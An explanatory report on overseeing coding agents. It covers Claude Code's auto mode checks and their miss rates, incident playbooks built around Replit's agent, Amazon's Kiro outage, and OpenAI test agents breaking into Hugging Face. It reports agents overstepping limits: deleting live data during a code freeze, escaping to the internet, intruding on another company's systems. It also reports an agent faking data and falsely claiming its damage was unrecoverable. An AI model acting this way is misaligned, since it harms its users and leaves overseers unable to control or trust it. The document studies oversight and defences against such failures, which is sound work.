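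The bill's chatbot provisions do not explicitly require companies to call the police. A company would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria, "if any", it uses for doing so. But the bill also lets the government add measures by regulation for users who express violent intentions, and these might one day include a duty to report them. Neilson's worry about pressure on companies is therefore reasonable. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists free expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights involved.

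British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs* (2026) reported that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November and that the bill had not yet passed both houses of Parliament.

If it passes, companies will have to disclose how many times they notified the police. That would show whether OpenAI's looser criteria had led to ten reports a year or ten thousand. To count the false alarms, the commission would also need to know what officers found when they followed up, which the companies may never learn.

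## Fewer approval prompts for a coding agent: Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked programmers for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, who read only the conversations that software had picked out for them, these programmers had no filter and had to spot a rare harmful action among dozens or hundreds of routine ones a day. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which software checks the actions and the agent carries on without asking.

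At launch, auto mode was available only on Team plans and required an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In August, Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By December, interactive sessions in recent versions started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments, where an agent can do little damage, but by September Anthropic treated isolation as optional.

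### Why the prompts protected so little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published at launch, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.99% of them. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of that gap has nothing to do with attention, since a user can dislike a safe plan.

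In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

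The testers were not protecting their own code, so a programmer who was might do better. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because they were just as low at the start.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command (a text instruction to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out more generally that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the organisation's policy states.

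### What runs, what is checked and what is refused

Auto mode treats actions differently according to the damage they could do.

| Treatment | Typical actions | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Reading and editing files in the project | No prompt |
| Checked first | Most shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere | No prompt if the action passes |
| Refused by default | Releasing software to customers, mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside, destroying files that existed before the session | A notice of the refusal, while Claude looks for another way |
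| Always referred to the user | Anything for which the user or employer has set a rule to ask | A prompt, as before |

Claude can freely edit files inside the project because programmers can review the changes afterwards in version control, which keeps the earlier versions. Users can permit some refused actions by naming the action and its target. They can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which stops Claude from sending its changes to the shared copy of the code. Anthropic warns that the check may stop applying such a limit in a long session, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

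Auto mode has a monitoring threshold of three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. When refusals reach either limit, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes.

No one is available to approve actions during an unattended run. In March, auto mode ended such a run when it reached the threshold. By September, the run continued without the blocked action, unless its operator had set up another way to handle the prompt. This suits people who leave an agent working overnight, but repeated refusals no longer stop an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions.

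### The published error rates

Anthropic has published results from several tests, most of them its own.

| Test | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions requested by Claude for Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what staff had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
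| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | 7% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", since it comes from real cases in which Claude was trying to be helpful. It is also the least precise, because 9 misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that staff refused at the time or that someone flagged later, so it excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

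In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the check might treat that as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users can reduce the risk by stating exactly what Claude may delete or overwrite.

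Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, and presents this as a sign that auto mode is working. But if each session had 26 checked actions, the 0.4% false positive rate alone would produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions.

Apollo Research, an outside safety company, tested auto mode's check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

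Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence that auto mode helped, because only 0.09% succeeded against those models without it. The test gave clearer evidence for OpenAI's automatic review, which was associated with a drop in successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% with full access to 5.8%. OpenAI released a new version of that review after the test.

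Anthropic or companies working with it produced all these figures. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an academic comparison, includes auto mode but uses an OpenAI model to do the checking, so it doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

### When a check makes unattended work worthwhile

An imperfect check can justify giving an agent more autonomy. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and causes $5,000 of damage, and the team can recover 80% of that from backups. The remaining loss is $1,000, so letting the agent run unchecked costs an average of 10 cents per action.

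A check that misses 17% of harmful actions reduces this to 1.7 cents. It also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If each false stop wastes $2 of time, that adds 0.8 cents, for a total of 2.5 cents.

Suppose that reviewing an action carefully takes 5 cents' worth of a programmer's attention. Running the agent unattended without a check would save those 5 cents but lose 10, so the programmer should keep reviewing. The check reduces the loss to 2.5 cents, which makes unattended work worthwhile. About 49 of every 50 stops would be false because harmful actions are so rare, but this is tolerable when a false stop causes little disruption.

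In general, a check widens autonomy when

*p* × *m* × *L* + *f* × *c* < *a* < *p* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss the team can't recover, *m* the share of harmful actions the check misses, *f* the share of harmless actions it blocks, *c* the cost of each false stop, and *a* the value of the attention saved. If *a* is larger than *p* × *L*, the agent can run unattended even without a check. If *a* is smaller than the left-hand side, the programmer should keep reviewing.

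The example depends heavily on how much of the damage the team can undo.

| Share of damage recoverable | Cost per action, unchecked | Cost per action, checked | Best choice if attention is worth 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 cents | 1.2 cents | Run unattended; the check saves money but isn't essential |
| 80% | 10 cents | 2.5 cents | Run unattended with the check |
| 40% | 30 cents | 5.9 cents | Review each action |
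| None | 50 cents | 9.3 cents | Review each action |

The check changes the decision only when the team can recover between about 51% and 90% of the damage. Better backups can therefore justify as much extra autonomy as a better check can. In this example, raising the recoverable share from 40% to 80% makes unattended work worthwhile even if the check stays the same.

An operator should therefore set autonomy separately for each kind of task. Osmani (2026) takes this view in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, asking what level of autonomy a task deserves and what verification would justify that level.

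### Where the calculation fails

An average is a poor guide when a single loss could be enormous. Suppose one action in 10 million exposes customer records and costs $20 million, none of it recoverable. That fault is 1,000 times rarer than the fault in the example, yet it adds an average of $2 per action without the check and 34 cents with it. A trial of 10,000 actions would almost certainly not reveal the fault, and a small company might not survive the loss.

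A fixed prohibition makes more sense for such losses. Anthropic has since put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the check should never approve. To do it anyway, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to occur together. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, three independent false refusals in a row would occur about once in 16 million sequences. Yet Anthropic tells users that repeated refusals usually mean the check lacks information about their systems. If one piece of missing information can cause several false refusals, one misunderstanding can presumably let through several harmful actions. A hundred agents given the same ambiguous instruction could make the same mistake at about the same time, and perhaps delete the backups needed to recover from it.

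Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Together, the testers and auto mode would have missed 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11% for auto mode alone.

### How users respond to more freedom

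Users may hand over riskier work because a check exists. In the invented example, if the work becomes six times as risky, expected harm with the check rises back to about 10 cents an action, the same as for the original work without the check. Unattended work stops being worthwhile at only about two and a half times the original risk.

The best evidence on how people delegate predates auto mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's other services for developers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main figures. New users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the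 work Claude does between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

These users seem to have switched from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That takes less attention, but an interruption may come too late to stop an irreversible action. Experience may not be the only cause of the switch. Heavy users may choose harder tasks, and people whom Claude disappointed early on may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

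Independent data suggest less intervention. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected coding sessions from real users and analysed the Claude Code sessions separately to compare them with Anthropic's. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. They more often corrected Claude after it had finished. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

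People were also letting Claude work alone for longer. The Decoder reports that the longest turns in Anthropic's study grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and in SWE-chat only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. Auto mode encourages longer turns because it nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. At the robotics company Nuro, research agents work overnight in auto mode and return finished code by morning. Anthropic has not published a comparison of how risky people's tasks were before and after they adopted auto mode, so the size of any effect on task risk is unknown.

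Longer unattended work also produces more code for people to review. Anthropic says business users in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In SWE-chat, changes from sessions where people left the coding to the agent introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written only by people. Auto mode checks for dangerous actions but lets edits within the project run freely, and version control can undo a flawed edit only after someone notices the flaw.

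### Whether a 17% miss rate is too high

A human reviewer who let through one dangerous action in six would look negligent, and an agent can take thousands of actions. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action, but argued that the check was a substantial improvement for those who had turned the prompts off.

The August experiment extended that argument to people who still used prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that testers saw. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. In the invented example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions leaves 8.6 cents of expected harm per action. That is more than three times the cost of running with the check, even before counting the reviewer's time.

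Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

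For ordinary coding with good backups, the reply to the objection is convincing, even if the testers were less careful than most programmers. To match the check, a person would have to catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous actions, hour after hour. The reply is much weaker where the stakes are high. If the loss in the example were ten times larger, careful review would be better than the check. The check would leave a cost of 17.8 cents an action, while a reviewer who caught 95% of harmful actions would bring the cost to 10 cents, half from harm and half from the reviewer's attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

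Such a reviewer can stay attentive only if there are few enough decisions to make. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic told Willison that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that agents on the company's research and engineering systems made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000, and around 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

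An employer can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long they take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends occasionally giving them a wrong but harmless proposal, and blocking the action if they approve it. A team that does well on these tests has reason to keep manual approval for its riskiest work, but one that approves nearly everything may be safer with the automatic check.

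## What an incident response playbook contains, applied to a deleted database

Letting a coding agent work unattended makes sense only if the team can undo most of the damage it might do. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, then told him that nobody could restore it. The agent was wrong, and a rollback had restored the data by the next day.

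A good playbook has facts like this ready before anyone needs them. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) sets out what a playbook should contain. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, published it in October 2025, three months after the deletion. Replit could not have followed it, but comparing the incident with the framework still shows where preparation would have helped.

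### What the agent deleted and what it reported

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out an agent that builds apps from plain-English instructions. His posts are the main source for what happened. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of a report in The Register, puts them in order.

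On 18 July Lemkin complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and reports. The same day he posted that it had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin later said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", referring to its errors.

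The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore a database and that it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked after all. As The Stack pointed out, Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin resumed using the agent that day. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze, seconds after he had complained online that nobody could enforce one on Replit.

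SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. According to a company announcement listed by PulseAugur, apps on Replit had until then used one database for both development and live customer data, so an agent working on unfinished code could reach the real records. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, with no technical limit to enforce it.

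### The six parts of a playbook

CoSAI says each playbook should cover one kind of incident and have six parts. The last column below shows only what became public, so Replit may have taken other steps internally.

| Part | What CoSAI's model would have prescribed | What was done |
|---|---|---|
| Incident type | A description, written in advance, of an agent acting against its instructions | Masad acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data |
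| Detection | Alerts from logs of the agent's actions, and a channel for reports from users | Lemkin found the loss himself and posted about it |
| Severity | A grade that people assign using written criteria | Lemkin asked the agent, which rated the damage 95 out of 100 |
| Containment | Disable the agent's tools or reduce its permissions | Lemkin kept using the agent, which broke a second freeze |
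| Recovery | Restore a version known to work, test it and monitor it closely | The rollback worked, although the agent had ruled it out |
| Communication | Messages approved in advance, sent by named people | Masad replied on social media with a refund offer and a list of changes |

CoSAI has a category that fits the Replit case, "rogue agentic AI", which it illustrates with the mild example of an agent that closes a curtain when someone says "thanks". But all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or instructions hidden in a document. A company that copied only these samples would have no playbook for an agent that does damage without an attacker, as Replit's agent and the retailer's refund agent did.

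Detection could have been unusually easy because an agent has no legitimate reason to change the database during a freeze. Most monitoring has to pick out rare harmful actions from many ordinary ones, but here Replit could have set the threshold at a single change and expected few false positives. The alert would have to come from the database's own log, since this agent had been producing fake reports.

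For severity, CoSAI advises responders to consider how far the damage has spread, how it affects customers and whether regulators will be involved. It leaves the levels to each organisation. A company like Replit might use an invented scale such as this one:

| Level | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent changes code during a freeze but deletes no data | The engineer on duty pauses that customer's agent |
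| 2 | One customer loses live data, and a tested backup exists | The engineer cuts that agent's access to live data and restores the backup |
| 3 | One customer loses live data without a tested backup, or several customers lose data | The person in charge cuts every agent's access to live data |
| 4 | The losses continue, or private data leaks | The person in charge takes the agent offline for everyone |

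On this scale, Lemkin's case would have started at level 3, because the agent had reported that no backup survived, and dropped to level 2 once the rollback worked. A responder who believed this false report could have restricted every customer because of it, so she should test the backup herself before doing almost anything else. The agent's score of 95 was no help, since the agent was wrong about whether the data was gone.

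The most useful message Lemkin could have received on 18 July was a short one from Replit, telling him that his data was probably recoverable and that he should stop the agent until someone had checked. Replit could have drafted that message months earlier. A public apology can wait a day, unless a legal reporting deadline falls sooner.

### Who may take a model offline

CoSAI distinguishes the person accountable for a decision from the person who carries it out. Its example has four roles, and an incident commander runs the response.

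| Activity | Accountable | Carries it out | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineer | Nobody |
| Investigate the cause | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander |
| Take a model offline | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance |
| Inform people outside | Legal and compliance | Communications | Incident commander |
| Write the review | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance, communications |

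The engineer who sees an alert can declare an incident without consulting anyone, but she must talk to the lawyers before taking a model offline. That is reasonable when a shutdown would break contracts with thousands of customers, but it is a bad rule for the first ten minutes because it delays the response, especially on a Friday evening. A company can avoid the delay by letting the engineer withdraw a single tool on her own authority and leaving the decision to take the model offline to the incident commander.

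A second difficulty is that the Replit case involved two organisations. CoSAI expects companies that develop agents to build in standard safety limits, and their customers to manage their own instructions and detect incidents. Lemkin could have stopped using the agent, but only Replit could change its database access. He also needed a quick way to contact someone who knew how recovery worked. Masad's reply began "We saw Jason's post", so Lemkin seems to have reached Replit through a public complaint, and a customer with fewer followers might have waited longer.

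### Saving the evidence before the rollback

Because an AI model may not repeat what it did, CoSAI wants investigators to keep the original outputs as well as the prompts, settings, model version and record of tool calls. Without the model version, a team can't tell whether a later test succeeded because the team fixed the problem or because the supplier changed the model. A company that runs its own model can copy the weights, but one that uses a supplier's model can usually record only the version name.

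Replit's rollback shows why evidence has to be saved before data is restored. According to the guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". The rollback that recovered Lemkin's data could therefore also have removed the conversation that explained the deletion. His screenshots preserved part of that conversation, and The Register's report does not mention a fuller copy.

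CoSAI advises teams to make these copies even before containment. That is right for measures that destroy evidence, such as clearing an agent's memory. But if copying takes 20 minutes and the agent is still deleting 1,000 records a minute, waiting for the copy costs 20,000 records. Revoking the agent's credentials, the keys that give it access to other systems, stops the damage within seconds and leaves the logs intact. It also works whatever the agent does next, whereas an instruction to stop depends on the agent obeying. A sensible order for a case like Lemkin's would be:

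1. Revoke the agent's credentials for the live database.
2. Copy the conversation, the log of tool calls and the damaged database, and record the model version, standing instructions and settings.
3. Restore the last good checkpoint to a separate copy and check that it is complete.
4. Add the legitimate changes that people made after the checkpoint, then switch customers to the restored copy.
5. Return the agent's access in stages, with closer monitoring than before.

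The fourth step matters most for a busy service. If the checkpoint was taken at 9 a.m. and the deletion happened at 3 p.m., a simple rollback also erases six hours of customers' work. The team can restore those records only if it still has the log of changes.

The agent's account of its motives is poor evidence. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent wrote it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes the real cause. A log of the commands is more reliable because it does not depend on the agent's interpretation of its own behaviour.

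### A tool, a model or the whole service

Responders then have to decide how much to switch off. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes graduated options from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use a model, disable a feature, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. Few of these options remain once a developer has published a model's weights.

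Withdrawing a tool is best when the damage depends on one kind of access, as it did at Replit. Rolling back to an earlier model makes more sense if the agent has started misusing several tools since an update. Shutting down the whole service is justified if harm continues after the agent is turned off, or if nobody can tell which part is causing it.

In an invented example, a platform runs 20,000 agent sessions an hour, 1 in 10,000 sessions deletes live data, and each deletion costs $20,000. Doing nothing therefore costs an average of $40,000 an hour. Blocking agents from live databases prevents 95% of the deletions and costs customers $1,000 an hour in lost work, for a total of $3,000 an hour including the remaining deletions. Turning the agent off prevents every deletion but costs $15,000 an hour in lost work, so the narrower measure is better.

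Suppose agents can also reach the data by a second route, so the block prevents only half the deletions. The total cost of using the block rises to $21,000 an hour, and turning the agent off becomes cheaper. The two options cost the same when the block prevents 65% of deletions. Responders who don't know what share their block prevents may reasonably choose the broader shutdown, and a good map of what each agent can reach could save them $12,000 an hour.

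### From the incident to a release test

CoSAI recommends holding the post-incident review within one to two weeks, giving every change an owner and a deadline, and adding the lessons to the checks that software passes before release. After the Replit deletion, one such check would put an agent in a project under a code freeze, with a copy of a live database and a task that is easier to finish by changing the data. The agent would pass if it left the data unchanged.

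That test takes about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a fault that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. The team can also test the permissions by trying to delete a record with the agent's credentials. The database should block the attempt. Permissions do not vary from run to run, so one attempt for each route to the data is enough until someone changes the settings.

Replit's main repair was of this second kind. Masad announced automatic separation of the development and live databases to prevent such deletions "categorically". According to the company's current documentation, however, the separation is automatic only on Replit's newer infrastructure, and users with older development databases have to turn it on when they publish.

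Other changes addressed the freeze and the false report about recovery. Replit introduced Plan Mode, in which users can discuss work with the agent without letting it change the code. According to LatestLY, Masad also said the agent had lacked the right internal documentation. In its 1 August changelog, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult all the company's documentation, and that a new display made it easier to tell development databases from live ones. Better documentation makes a wrong answer about rollback less likely, but a responder should still test the rollback.

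Two months after the deletion, Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025) announced a choice of four autonomy levels, from carrying out a list of tasks to planning entirely alone. Replit did not link this to Lemkin's case, but the sequence fits the optimists' argument about controls. Once an agent can't reach live data, the worst result of giving it more freedom is usually damage to a development copy.

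### Amazon, Kiro and the meaning of "user error"

Replit's chief executive accepted that the agent had caused the deletion. Amazon, by contrast, denied that its coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. According to a summary of the article in The Standard, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

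In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the outage. It called the Financial Times's report of a second AWS outage involving AI "entirely false". The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, attributes the claim of a second outage to three employees.

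Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. An anonymous source quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* put more emphasis on the decision to let the agent work "without intervention", and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon argued that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo accepted this but objected that an AI agent had made this one.

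Both explanations can be true, because the outage required an agent that chose to delete the environment and a role that permitted the deletion. But a company that blames access will narrow its roles and add approvals, while one that blames the agent will test its judgement and perhaps withdraw it. If the company records the event as user error, nobody may think to write a test for the next version of the agent.

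Fixing access usually prevents more of these accidents than making the agent more careful. Suppose a role that is too broad is used for 10,000 tasks a week, and that people wrongly delete a live system once in 100,000 tasks while agents do so once in 5,000. People would cause one accident every ten weeks, and agents would cause two a week. Making the agent as careful as a person would still leave one accident every ten weeks, but removing the unnecessary permission to delete live systems would prevent them all.

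The remedy fails when the job requires the dangerous permission. An agent that clears out old test systems has to be able to delete things, and its role can't be restricted to deleting only systems that are actually out of date, rather than ones that just look it. The company then has to rely on the agent's judgement or have someone check it. Amazon's additional safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which provides some of that checking, although the company insists that AI was not to blame. TechRadar reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, so outsiders can't check how much the agent's behaviour contributed.

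### Japan's two questions

Japan's approach partly avoids the argument over labels. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (January 2026) notes that an AI incident may first look like an ordinary computer failure, and that people may recognise the role of AI only after analysing it. The institute's framework, the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), adds two questions to the standard American guidance: can the operator see what the AI system is doing and why, and can the operator limit the harm to the part that is going wrong?

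If operators can both see a fault and intervene, they can contain an incident quickly and recover. If they can see a fault but can't intervene, they have only limited control. If they can intervene but can't see the cause, they tend to shut down more than necessary, as in the $12,000 example. If they can do neither, the institute considers the situation unmanaged and the most dangerous of the four.

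Lemkin could see that the agent was breaking his freeze but had no way to enforce it. Separating the databases improved control but did not make the agent's reasoning easier to understand. At AWS, the permissions were broader than people realized, and an accurate list of each role's permissions might have revealed the danger in advance.

CoSAI's framework is more useful to an engineer in the middle of an incident, because it has roles, steps and checklists. The AI-IRS is a conceptual framework that leaves detailed procedures to later guides. It is most useful for planning, because a company can place each of its AI systems in one of the four situations and see which need better logs and which need a switch that turns off one function at a time.

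The institute also suggests that AI could judge the scope of an incident and how to limit it, since people may be too slow. Replit's agent shows the risk of using the system under investigation for this. A separate system would be safer, but CoSAI cautions that attackers can also target AI tools used to investigate incidents. An AI judge could reasonably be allowed to cut off access, which is easy to restore, but not to declare data lost or an incident over.

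### Plans for incidents beyond one company

Replit and AWS could both still control their agents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is about a far more extreme event, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Nothing of this kind has happened. Gruetzemacher argues for making infrastructure more resilient in advance, because no response could work if regaining control were impossible. For cases where it would be extremely costly, he proposes two kinds of response.

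Circuit breakers are automatic interventions prepared in advance for accidents, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. They suit accidents because many independent systems that drive one another out of control will stop once something breaks the connection between them. An AI system that deliberately resists control could adapt to a fixed measure, so Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise increasingly severe steps against it. He divides both kinds of response into three classes by severity.

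| Class | Accident | Deliberate resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic shutdown switches, restricted environments, approval by a person | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against them |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing | Shutting down parts of networks, cutting off computing power, an international response |
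| 2 | Shutdowns in several countries, separating their infrastructure | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power and production |

A single company could build most of the class 0 measures for accidents, and Gruetzemacher thinks society can introduce circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. The higher classes are less automatic than the term "circuit breaker" suggests, because regulators or several governments have to act. They are also dangerous in themselves. He acknowledges that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, so a false alarm at class 2 might itself be a catastrophe.

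The two-track design depends on knowing early whether an incident is an accident, but Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification. Amazon and the Financial Times still disagreed about the cause of a small outage after it was over, and a government with a few hours to decide might have much less evidence than they had. That favours starting with measures that suit both accidents and hostile incidents, such as isolating the affected systems, and postponing those that make sense only for hostile incidents.

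His distinction between containing a threat and removing it also applies to small incidents. If responders lift containment before dealing with the cause, they restore the conditions that produced the incident. At Replit, the rollback on 19 July restored the data but did not stop the agent from ignoring freezes, and the agent ignored another one the next day.

### Nobody named to withdraw a deployment

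CoSAI's table specifies who may take a model offline. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, with two independent colleagues, looked for the same information in what the leading AI developers publish. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), they combined public safety frameworks, system cards and laws into a description of a typical developer that uses coding agents internally. They then checked whether each safety task had someone to perform it and a way to tell whether it had worked.

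They found a named role that could expand a deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit was complete, but none that could narrow one. Four other tasks had no named owner, including reporting incidents, deciding whether to pause or restrict a model, and assessing catastrophic risk, which California law requires of large developers. The rules for technical controls, such as access limits and monitoring, were much more detailed.

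Carlucci and colleagues stress that this finding is about public documents. A developer may have given someone the job without announcing it, and their composite developer does not describe any particular company. OpenAI's later rule on pausing a run after a serious alert fills part of the gap, but it names teams rather than a person and doesn't specify who would withdraw a model from customers.

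The imbalance matters because widening access pleases colleagues who are waiting for the model, while withdrawing it interrupts their work and may turn out to be a mistake. Someone without clear authority to withdraw access is therefore likely to ask a superior first. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes that a monitoring warning can also arrive after a colleague has already approved the agent's change. Small exceptions to permissions, each reasonable on its own, can accumulate until an agent or engineer has far more access than anyone intended.

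### Do playbooks shorten incidents?

There is little evidence that playbooks shorten AI incidents, and most of it is expert opinion. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. These experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective areas for further work on AI security, but not among the ten most important. Both rankings are plausible, since a playbook takes little effort to write but doesn't prevent incidents by itself. Neither ranking measures whether teams with playbooks recover faster.

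In the Replit case, the obstacle to recovery was a false belief about the rollback, which one correct sentence could have removed. Replit's quick-start guide already contained that sentence, but it made no difference until someone tried the rollback. An unread playbook would have failed in the same way, so the benefit of a playbook probably comes as much from rehearsing it as from the document. CoSAI recommends discussing an imagined incident every quarter, practising containment and recovery, and measuring how long they take.

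Those drills could supply the missing evidence with little effort. A company could randomly choose five of ten similar teams to receive a playbook, then have each of the ten restore a deleted database. If the playbook made no difference, all five teams that had it would finish before the other five in only about one of every 252 such trials.

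## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and OpenAI's response

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found out four days after the announcement that the agents were its own.

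### From the first warning to the published reports

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security software raises an alert; staff let the hacking test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI shuts down an internal service that agents have taken over |
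| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
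| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Most of the delay was in detection. The agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July, and an alert exposed them eleven and a half days later, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that alert. The next day they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, which helped them connect the two incidents. OpenAI told the public a day later.

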